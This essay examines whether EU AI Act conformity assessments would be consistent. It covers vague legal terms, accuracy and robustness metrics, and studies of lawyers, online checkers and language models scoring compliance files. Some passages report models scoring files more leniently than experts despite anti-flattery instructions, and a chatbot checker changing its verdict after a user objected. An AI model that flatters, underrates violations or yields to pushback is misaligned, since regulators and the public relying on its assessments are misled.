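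Article 9, on risk management, requires the firm to look for "reasonably foreseeable" risks and to reduce them until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". A caller may whisper because an attacker is in the next room. One firm will treat whispering as foreseeable and test for it, while another will consider it too rare. The article does not specify who judges the remaining risk, but before sale it can only be the firm. The firm must also test the classifier against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. This prevents it from choosing a threshold to fit the results, but it can still choose a low one at the start. JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards, is working on a standard for risk management. The standard will probably not define "acceptable", because the committee's members are reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights.

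Article 10 requires the firm's data sets to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place where customers will use the system. If the firm trained its classifier on calls from Vienna and sells it in rural Tyrol, it has to decide how many calls in Tyrolean dialect are sufficient. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give a reason for the loose wording: providers often rely on data that others collected, so a standard that demanded complete control over all data would block legitimate products. They want the amount of evidence required to depend on the risk. A standard like the one they propose would make every provider record where its data came from, how it processed them and what biases it found. An assessor could then easily compare two firms' records, but would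 still have to decide whether 50 Tyrolean calls were enough.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". For remote biometric identification, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for emergency calls. One provider might give call-takers a button to override the ranking and treat that as sufficient. Another might measure how often call-takers notice a wrong ranking when they have 20 seconds per call. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require an interface that lets operators inspect the main factors behind an output, override it and record their decision. Assessors could check for these features, but an operator who has all three may still miss a wrong ranking.

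Article 15 requires systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them. JTC 21 plans to cover accuracy and robustness in a single standard, prEN 18229-2.

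The Commission will review each finished standard against a checklist it has agreed with CEN-CENELEC. The text must be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests must be reproducible. Under the same checklist, drafters should also avoid interpreting legal requirements. These criteria are hard to satisfy together when the law requires only that something be "appropriate". Requiring a call classifier to catch 90% of critical calls, for example, would remove an arbitrary choice but would also decide what the law means. Without a number in the standard, each provider would choose its own. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against the checklist and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

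### Four decisions behind an accuracy figure

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of outputs that are correct. The Commission's request to the standards organisations defines it more broadly as the system's ability to do the task its developers designed it for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use skin cancer to show how much these meanings can differ. One melanoma detection app is advertised as 99.8% accurate. If 2 moles in 1,000 were malignant, software that called every mole harmless would be just as accurate but would find no cancers.

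They identify four decisions a provider must make before it can call a system accurate enough. The first is the choice of metric, which can reverse the ranking of two products, as it did with the two X-ray systems.

The second open question is how to balance several metrics. Developers often combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found) into an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A system with 60% precision and 90% recall scores 0.72, and so does one with 90% precision and 60% recall, but the first misses one melanoma in ten and the second misses four. A developer can weight the formula towards recall, but recall's influence on the score is not proportional to the weight, so an outsider would struggle to tell from the score how much the developer cared about missed cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues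 would prefer providers to report each metric separately. This makes the trade-off visible, although the provider must then choose a threshold for each metric.

Next, the provider decides how to measure. Test data should resemble the software's future patients, but matching them on one characteristic at a time can leave gaps. Suppose that half the future patients are women, a tenth have dark skin, and the two characteristics are unrelated. A test set of 1,000 images should then include about 50 of dark-skinned women. A set with only 5 such images could still match both proportions, with 500 images of women and 100 of people with dark skin. Software that fails on dark-skinned women could therefore pass the test. Providers must also decide how to treat several images of one patient, because software may do better on patients whose images were in its training data than on new ones.

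The last decision is where to set the threshold. A provider could require its software to match the average dermatologist or the best one. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up should arguably do better than dermatologists, but software that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer might be useful at a lower level. If the software does something nobody did before, there is no human performance to compare it with, so the provider has to decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

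Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not expect harmonised standards to settle these questions, partly because scientists have not agreed on acceptable error rates. Existing international standards on testing software and evaluating machine learning also concentrate on procedure. The researchers therefore expect prEN 18229-2 to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics and what to document, leaving the difficult choices to providers and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the Act. The standard is unfinished, however, and the final text may settle more than they expect.

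The Act sets no numeric threshold, and the same researchers reject uniform thresholds as unworkable. They want providers to make the four decisions deliberately and write down their reasons. That would help an authority that investigates after sale, but only if someone reads the reasons and is willing to disagree with them.

### Robust in what respect, and against what?

Robustness is harder to define than accuracy because it concerns how performance changes when conditions change. One of the few European documents on the subject, a technical report on neural networks adopted from ISO and IEC, describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system could literally do. Tamponi and colleagues consider a narrower definition, in which a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, but find that someone must still decide which changes count as small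 and how steady the performance has to be.

They argue that the answers to their two questions, robustness "of what" and "to what", depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They illustrate this by comparing two published studies of software that detects disease in medical images. Both studies use the same general kind of neural network.

| | Kidney cancer in tissue images | Signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
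| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat tested | Deliberate manipulation of the images | A different population of patients |
| Test | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | Training on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then testing on American images |
| Measure | AUROC before and after, and the attacks' success rate | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen ill patient than to a randomly chosen healthy one. Each team could call its system robust based on its own test, but a hospital could not learn from either test how the system would have done on the other. Tamponi and colleagues consider both choices reasonable. Tampering is a plausible danger in a digital pathology laboratory, as is a change of population for X-ray software sold abroad. But a provider that wanted an easy pass could use the same reasoning to pick the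 threat its system handles best.

The drafters have received differing guidance on how detailed the standards should be. A report by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, called for a small number of general requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. In its formal request, the Commission went further towards detail, asking for verifiable specifications and, where the drafters cannot cover every use, at least a range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them. Tamponi and colleagues think the current and planned robustness standards do not meet that request, and they warn that general wording could lead to "superficial compliance".

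One proposed remedy is to add standards for particular fields beneath the general ones. Each field would have a list of the disturbances its systems are likely to encounter, matched to suitable tests. The standards organisations would also keep a public collection of good practice, to which providers could contribute new methods between revisions. This would deal with standards going out of date, but the organisations would have to examine contributions carefully, because a provider has an incentive to recommend tests that its own product passes.

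### One classifier, two verdicts

Suppose the firm tests its emergency-call classifier on 10,000 calls, of which 500 are critical. The classifier misses 100 critical calls and raises 190 false alarms. When the firm repeats the test with noise on the lines, the classifier misses 175 critical calls and again raises 190 false alarms. The table compares these results with those of a useless system that marks every call as not critical.

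| Measure | Clear lines | Noisy lines | Useless system, on either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy: share of all calls judged correctly | 97.1% | 96.35% | 95% |
| Sensitivity: share of critical calls caught | 80% | 65% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of the shares judged correctly among critical and other calls | 89% | 81.5% | 50% |

One provider might define "appropriate" as at least 95% accuracy and "robust" as losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy on noisy lines. The classifier passes, because its accuracy falls by 0.75 points. Another provider might require 90% sensitivity, and the same classifier, with the same errors on the same calls, fails even on clear lines.

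The useless system also passes the first provider's test. It scores 95% because 95% of calls are not critical, and noise cannot lower that score. An authority would therefore have good grounds to reject the test, since a system that never detects an emergency cannot do the task its developers designed it for. The Commission's definition of accuracy helps to limit interpretive latitude here. But the provider carries out its own assessment, so the authority might object only after emergency services had started using the software.

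It is harder to choose between two providers that both measure sensitivity but require different levels, such as 75% and 90%. The stricter provider is not necessarily right. Suppose the firm could reach 90% on clear lines only by making the classifier flag calls more readily, which raised false alarms from 190 to 900. It would then mark 1,350 calls as critical instead of 590, and the share that were real emergencies would fall from about two in three to one in three. Some callers with heart attacks might wait behind callers with sprained ankles. A sensitivity of 75% might improve on having no software if staff answer every call at once and the software only adds an on-screen warning, but even 90% could be too low if the software decides who waits.

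Sampling error can also change the verdict. With 500 critical calls, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. If the provider required 78%, the classifier would pass on the measured figure but fail if the whole interval had to be above the threshold. Article 15 does not specify which criterion applies.

The choice of disturbance also matters. A provider that tested robustness to regional accents instead of noise might never discover that the classifier misses 35% of critical calls on a bad line. If prEN 18229-2 is as procedural as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, each of these providers could follow it by recording its metric, its threshold and its reasons. The arithmetic does not measure how often real assessors would disagree about such a file.

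### The case for general standards

There are serious arguments for general standards. Bisconti and Galisai point out that without any standard, every provider would have to devise its own way to show that its system is good enough, and every assessor would have to start afresh with each file. A general standard can at least specify the kinds of test, the format of the results and the contents of the file. An assessor would then know where to find the sensitivity on noisy lines, and could quickly see that it was 65% or that the provider had never measured it.

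They accept that such a standard cannot contain meaningful thresholds, and would put those in separate profiles for each sector. For example, a general standard might describe how to test whether performance holds up under stress, and a medical profile would then set the minimum sensitivity for deciding which patients a doctor sees first. A rail profile could use the same test with a different limit, so laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise.

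General standards can also make AI tests easier to repeat. Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so two laboratories cannot expect identical results. Bisconti and Galisai propose testing whether measured properties stay stable instead. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and the sources of randomness to get a baseline, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results changed. Under this approach, if the firm reported 80% sensitivity from its best run, it would also have to show the spread across the others.

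There is also a practical argument for general standards. JTC 21 has missed two deadlines for a fairly small set of them, and separate standards for emergency calls, exam marking and credit scoring would require many more experts. Tamponi and colleagues concede that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain.

Both sides want a general layer with more specific ones beneath it, so they disagree less than their emphasis suggests. JTC 21 is preparing documents on computer vision and language processing, but these are kinds of task rather than uses, so the language processing document would have to cover both emergency calls and a shop's chatbot. If the Commission cites a general standard on accuracy before anyone writes a profile for emergency calls, a provider could choose a lenient threshold, document it properly and still claim the presumption of conformity.

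The Commission could prevent this by applying its checklist strictly and refusing to cite a standard that leaves such a choice open. But providers would then have no standard on accuracy, perhaps close to the date when the rules start to apply. In February 2026, the Commission was not planning to write common specifications, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

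### Why drafting records matter

When a clause is unclear, its drafting history can help a reader decide what it means. Suppose the standard on accuracy requires tests "under representative conditions", and a provider wonders whether these include noisy lines. The minutes might show that a delegate proposed mentioning background noise and the committee thought it too obvious to need saying, which would support a strict reading. Or they might show that the committee rejected the idea because of the cost, which would support a lenient one.

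Only people inside the process can consult those records. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) says that all current projects are confidential. A code of conduct also bars participants from revealing other attendees' identities or employers, unless the official minutes include this information or the person agrees. A firm with an employee on the committee can ask what a phrase was supposed to mean, while competitors without one have to pay for that advice or guess.

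In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group had accused large technology companies of promoting permissive standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open up minutes and working documents.

The Commission replied that it did not hold the minutes or a list of affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission also cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. In Gornet's count of one working group, governments and universities together supplied only about a quarter. The two figures cover different groups and categories,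 so both may be right. But "independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and outsiders cannot check this without the affiliations.

The legal dispute was about when a standard becomes law. In 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this applies only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal. Before that, it considers drafts and minutes to be preparatory papers without legal effect, and says that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in a letter (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

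Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it conducts a meaningful review of the substance of their work before approving it. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions, which the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the decision on 27 November.

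Publishing the committee's minutes would not resolve every dispute about wording. Two delegations may have accepted "representative conditions" for opposite reasons, and the minutes would then show that the committee never agreed on a meaning. Delegates might also compromise outside the minuted meetings if they knew that competitors and campaigners would read the minutes. Anyone can already comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but they see the proposed text without the arguments that led to it.

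Access to the committee's minutes would be especially useful to those who can challenge a standard. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The minutes would make it easier for an objector to show that the committee had noticed a gap, such as a missing threshold for emergency calls, and had chosen to leave it to providers.

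## Would assessors of AI systems agree with one another?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no body of AI Act certificates to compare. Researchers have instead asked lawyers to score invented or incomplete documentation, put the same scenarios through online compliance checkers, certified a system of their own, and used language models as assessors. The lawyers' scores are the most useful because several people judged the same file, which hardly ever happens in the evidence on medical devices.

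### Notified bodies under the Act

It is unclear whether any country has designated a notified body under the AI Act yet. The German testing company DEKRA came close in March 2026, when the Dutch Accreditation Council made it the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems, according to BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* (2026). But only notified bodies may carry out these audits, and accreditation alone does not make a company a notified body. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Notification* explains that a national authority must also tell the Commission and the other member states that it has verified and designated the body.

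Bodies that assess medical devices may have to wait longer to be designated under the AI Act. In May 2026, Team-NB said that designation could begin only after the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the devices before August 2028. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council say that compliance is more burdensome than expected partly because national arrangements for conformity assessment were late. IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments, still lists guidelines on the competences and designation of these bodies as planned.

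### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two assessors who agree on eight files out of ten may owe much of that agreement to luck. Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic that corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the assessors agree no more than if someone had shuffled their verdicts at random.

Suppose two assessors each pass five of ten dossiers and agree on eight. Their observed disagreement is 2 in 10, or 0.2. The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from all 20 (ten passes and ten fails) differ. Whatever the first verdict is, 10 of the remaining 19 are the opposite, so the expected disagreement is 10/19, or about 0.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.53, or about 0.62.

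Now suppose each assessor passes nine of the ten dossiers, but they fail different ones. They still agree on eight, all of them passes. The pooled verdicts now include 18 passes and only two fails, so two drawn at random would differ just 19% of the time. The assessors differ on 20% of the dossiers, slightly more than chance would predict, so alpha falls to −0.06.

Klaus Krippendorff, who developed the measure, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. When verdicts are scores on a scale, researchers normally use a version of alpha that treats a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

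### Six legal experts and 120 invented files

Firms rarely publish their technical documentation, so for *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts of such documentation for fictional high-risk systems. There were 15 excerpts for each of eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt addressed one article of the AI Act: Article 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (record-keeping), 14 (human oversight) or 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

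Six people with legal training (qualified lawyers, law graduates and law students) then acted as assessors. All six listed regulation as a specialism and attended a training session on the Act. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply with the article) to 5 (very likely) and wrote down their reasons. They also rated how plausible the excerpts were as real documentation, with a median rating of 4 out of 5.

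Alpha for the compliance scores was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate but too low for strong conclusions. If assessors gave pass-or-fail verdicts and passed half of all files, an alpha of 0.651 would mean that two assessors disagreed on about 17 files in 100. If the files came from real firms, those 17 verdicts could depend on which assessor each firm got.

### Strict people or unclear text?

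Two of the six annotators accounted for much of the disagreement. One tended to score low (average bias −0.917 points) and the other high (+0.600). Without these two, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because dropping annotators after seeing their scores would overstate agreement. Removing the two most extreme people from almost any group of six would increase agreement.

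Consistent harshness or leniency is fairly easy to correct, because an assessor who learns that colleagues score the same files a point higher can adjust. Disagreement caused by an unclear clause is harder to correct. One assessor may score higher than another on one file and lower on the next, and they cannot find out who read the law correctly by comparing scores.

The two causes are difficult to separate in practice, though. Suppose the law required software for emergency calls to catch 90% of critical calls, and a file showed that a system caught 87%. A strict annotator and a lenient one would both fail it. If the law required only an "appropriate" level, the strict annotator could fail the file and the lenient one could pass it, and they could disagree in the same way on every file. A difference that looks like personal habit in the statistics may therefore come from interpretive latitude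 that each annotator always uses in the same direction.

The differences between articles suggest that the wording does affect agreement. The annotators disagreed most over Articles 10 and 15, which both rely heavily on open-ended words. The standard deviation of the scores for a single file averaged 0.638 under Article 10 and 0.612 under Article 15. For comparison, scores of 3, 4 and 4 have a standard deviation of 0.47, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.82. The scores for a typical file under these articles therefore differed modestly, rather than ranging from certain compliance to certain breach.

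The largest disagreement was under Article 9, where a credit-scoring file received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Differences in general strictness are unlikely to explain this alone, because even the strictest and most lenient annotators were only about a point and a half apart on average. The scores don't show whether the annotator who gave the 1 misread the file or saw a serious gap that the other two missed or excused.

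Annotators could also mark a file as difficult to score, but few did. Marino and colleagues suspect that the annotators struggled to tell which cases were hard. If notified bodies' staff have the same trouble, they will not know when to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

Real assessors might agree more than these six annotators did. The annotators had to apply the Act's articles directly, in September 2025, without harmonised standards. A standard that fixed the metrics and the contents of the file would probably have brought their scores closer together. The annotators also could not ask the provider questions, whereas compliance professionals told the researchers that real assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators.

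But there are also reasons to expect less agreement among notified bodies. All six annotators had the same training, and each read a short excerpt about a single article. Notified bodies will train their staff separately and read whole files, where there is more to disagree about. They must also decide whether to issue a certificate, so an assessor who would have given a 3 has to choose yes or no.

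### Three lawyers and 324 comparisons

A second group of lawyers reached a similar, moderate level of agreement. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested a tool of the same name that uses a language model to check descriptions of AI systems against several laws. For the test, they hired three licensed attorneys, each with six to ten years of practice, through a freelancing website. The attorneys compared each of 18 passages about three AI systems with each of 18 articles from the EU AI Act and California's consumer privacy law, which made 324 pairs. They gave each pair two scores from 0 to 5, one for how relevant the passage was to the article and one for how badly it violated the article.

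Yang and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pairs rather than between the lawyers scoring them. The coefficient was 0.594 for violations, so about two-fifths of the variation in those scores came from the lawyers or from chance. It was only slightly higher, at 0.639, for relevance, which an assessor has to judge before considering whether a system complies.

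These figures cannot be compared directly with AIReg-Bench's alpha, because the statistic and the task differed. The lawyers also worked quickly, taking 8.7 hours on average, or about a minute and a half per pair. Between them they had practised in the EU, the Americas, the UK and the Middle East, and may have brought different legal habits. Notified-body staff who spend weeks on a file and work under one legal system might do better.

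### Online compliance checkers

A small firm without a lawyer may turn first to a free online compliance checker. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, including one with an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. They wrote six scenarios, ranging from an email spam filter to software that screens CVs, and entered each into the eight checkers that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

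They did not calculate how often the checkers agreed, but they found that the result could depend on how a question was worded. In one checker, any system that performs "real-time biometric identification" counts as a prohibited practice. The question in another is about real-time remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to the Act's ban. A shop that uses live face recognition to spot banned customers would therefore be classed as prohibited in the first checker but not, by that question, in the second.

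Even a single checker built on a chatbot gave inconsistent answers. Given the same scenario, the GPT-4o version classed a system as prohibited and the GPT-5 version classed it as high-risk. In another conversation, the checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. Tao and colleagues consider high-risk correct in both cases, so this objection corrected an error, but a mistaken one might have changed the answer just as easily.

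The study is weak evidence about how notified bodies would judge a file, because most of the checkers only sort systems into the Act's risk categories. At most five of the 12 checkers covered each of Articles 9 to 15, and the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers did not cover those articles in any detail. Average report length ranged from 46 words for one checker to 1,023 for another. On average, 65% of the sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely", which makes disagreement difficult to count, because a report that says some obligations "may apply" is compatible with almost any verdict.

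Two firms could also describe the same system differently. Tao and colleagues filled in every questionnaire from prepared fact sheets, and they did not see any checker verify that a user's answers were complete or consistent. Ordinary users would probably get more varied results.

### A team that certified its own system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took the role of a provider. Their system recognises emotions for RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. They rebuilt the software and assessed it for reliability and fairness, two of the six dimensions in a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation.

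The first version of the software chose the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, which the team had considered acceptable. Tests then showed that the software's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess. Assessors with the same standards can therefore reach different verdicts if only some of them test the product. In this case, an assessor who read the accuracy figure might have passed the software, and one who ran the software might have refused.

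After the team added training images and enlarged the model, accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 79%. The team concluded that the software satisfied both dimensions, but another assessor could have disagreed on at least two points.

- *Age.* Accuracy was only 45.6% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. Autischer and colleagues accepted this because they could not find more training images of old people, who were not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would need solving before certification for other uses.
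- *Confidence.* The team counted the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability. But if 79% is the average over all test images, the software is now more confident than its accuracy of 68% justifies, and a stricter assessor could treat that as a new fault.

Only one team assessed the software, so there is no measure of agreement between assessors. The result does show how many judgements a provider makes before reaching a favourable verdict. Under the AI Act, the provider of such a system would currently need a notified body, because emotion recognition counts as a biometric use and the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

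### Language models as assessors

Language models are appealing for this work partly because they are cheap. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an assessment can take people up to two and a half days and cost €7,500. PASTA compares a system's documentation with five laws in under two minutes for about $3. According to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*, a panel at a November 2026 conference discussed how notified bodies and healthcare manufacturers are using AI.

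Marino and colleagues gave their 120 excerpts to ten language models, with nearly the same instructions as the human annotators. They compared each model's score with the median of the three human scores. The table shows six of the ten models. Weighted kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

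| Model | Weighted kappa | Average lean (plus means more lenient than the median expert) | Average gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 0.600 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

The best models scored close to the median expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point on all but seven of the 120 excerpts. Five of the ten models were more lenient than the median on average and five were stricter, but the lenient ones differed from it by more. The most lenient, o3 mini, scored above the median on 54.2% of excerpts and below it on only 1.7%, even though the researchers had worded the instructions to discourage flattery.

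The researchers also asked GPT-4o for "harsh" and "critical" responses. This made it less lenient, but it did worse on the other three measures, including how well it ranked the files from worst to best.

PASTA, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, was also lenient, tending to rate severe violations as less severe than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues call this pattern "conservative", but in a safety assessment, underrating a violation is more dangerous than overrating it. PASTA's violation scores were within one point of the lawyers' median for 94% of the pairs, but most violations were minor or absent, so a program that always answered 0 would also have scored well. The rank correlation with the lawyers' median was 0.626.

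All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones that may well match the median expert more closely. The figures for o3 mini and GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how well the models now available to an assessor would do. But a closer match with the median expert would not show that the scores were right.

### Why matching the median does not show validity

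The credit-scoring file with scores of 1, 5 and 5 has a median of 5, so a model that gives it a 5 gets full marks and a model that gives it a 1 is four points off. If the annotator who gave the 1 had noticed a real breach, the model that missed the breach would get the better score.

The same could be true of other files. The researchers steered two-thirds of the excerpts towards a breach, yet 154 of the 360 human scores (43%) were 4 or 5. The model that generated the excerpts may have left out some of the breaches, or the annotators may have missed them. Marino and colleagues used the annotators' scores as the reference, so a model that missed the same breaches would look more accurate.

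Gemini's 0.863 compares the model with the median of three opinions, while the annotators' 0.651 compares individuals with one another. A median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than a single person's opinion. The two figures therefore do not show that the model is more reliable than a lawyer. A fair comparison would test how closely each annotator matched the median of the others.

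Language models could make notified bodies agree more without making them more accurate. If every body used the same model with the same instructions, they would nearly always reach the same verdict on a file, and any weakness in the model would affect all of them. A body that switched to a newer model might reverse some of its verdicts on unchanged files, as the chatbot checker did.

Providers could exploit such a model too. Marino and colleagues warn that developers might manipulate their documentation to get a favourable result. A firm with access to the model its notified body uses could submit draft after draft until one passed, changing only how it describes the product.

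## Can reviewers recognise a weak safety argument?

A firm can comply with every clause of a standard and still give its assessor an argument that does not support its conclusion. Suppose a standard requires the maker of a pedestrian detector for cars to test it "on sufficient data" and record the results. The firm photographs 1,000 adults crossing the road in daylight, and the detector finds 990 of them. The firm could then argue in any of these ways.

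| Weakness | The firm's argument | What is wrong with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence about the wrong conditions | It found 99% of pedestrians, so it will protect people on winter evenings. | Winter evenings are dark, and the firm has no images taken in the dark. |
| Unstated assumption | The manual limits the detector to daytime use, so the daytime test is enough. | This assumes that drivers read the manual and switch the detector off at dusk. |
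| Claim wider than its test | It found 99% of pedestrians by day, so by day it detects everyone on the road. | The firm tested no children, wheelchair users or cyclists. |
| "We followed the standard" | We carried out and recorded every test that the standard requires, so the detector is safe. | The standard left the choice of data to the firm, which chose daylight. |

All four arguments rest on a true test result. UL Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez address the appeal to the standard in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*. They point out that showing that a firm followed the prescribed process cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient for the claim.

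The firm could make its argument sound by claiming less. The test supports the claim that the detector finds at least 98% of adults crossing in daylight, and the car could switch the detector off automatically in the dark, although this would make the product less useful.

### Flaws in published safety cases

Professionals make similar mistakes. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three published safety cases for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. One was for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, another was for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and the third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all airspace managed by the members of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Two of the researchers read each case separately and marked faulty reasoning, then agreed on which marks were real flaws.

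| Safety case | Flaws found by reader A | Flaws found by reader B | Found by both | Different flaws in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 8 | 45 |

In the spacing case, the writers gave four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one was relevant. The other three showed that various parts of the training had been specified, which could be equally true of bad training. In the airspace study, the writers argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering how controllers hand aircraft over between regions. In the waste case, the writers claimed to have treated uncertainties conservatively but offered no evidence of it.

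The two readers had only 8 of the 45 flaws in common. This is partly because the spacing case repeated one bad inference 15 times, and reader A stopped marking it after the first few. But even if those repeats count as a single flaw that both readers found, they share only 5 of 31 flaws, or 16%.

Such a small overlap suggests that both readers missed many flaws. On the adjusted count, reader B found 12 flaws, and reader A had found 5 of those 12, or 42%. If reader A found 42% of all the flaws, then the 24 on reader A's list imply a total of about 58, including 27 that neither reader found. This is a rough estimate that assumes the two readers' finds were independent and every flaw was equally easy to spot.

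Greenwell and colleagues used two readers to get a fuller list, not to measure agreement. Neither reader needed to be an expert in air traffic or nuclear waste, and Reader A had more training in logic than the other. Both found the waste case the most convincing of the three. Two assessors may therefore rank files in the same order and still give a firm quite different lists of things to fix.

The researchers used these flaws and five existing catalogues of bad arguments to compile a list of 33 fallacies for safety reviewers, in eight groups. Reviewers look up fallacies by the kind of argument they are reading. If it relies on statistics, for example, they check the mathematical fallacies, which include the unrepresentative sample that spoils the daytime test. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would try to pick out the fallacious arguments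 in a set, with only some participants using the list. Such a trial would measure validity as well as agreement, provided the researchers knew which arguments were flawed. Marino and colleagues did not know this for certain about the AI Act files they gave to lawyers.

A second reader would catch more flaws but would also cost more. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues note in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016) that people review safety arguments by hand, which requires expensive expertise.

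### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract from *The Nimrod Review* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

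Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the Nimrod accident. Such a safety case would have identified the fire risks from a duct and from a modification for in-flight refuelling, according to paragraphs reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Instead, the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

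That record was weaker evidence than it sounds. If a hidden fault destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every 40 years on average, the fleet would still have a 47% chance of flying for 30 years without such a loss (e^(−30/40)).

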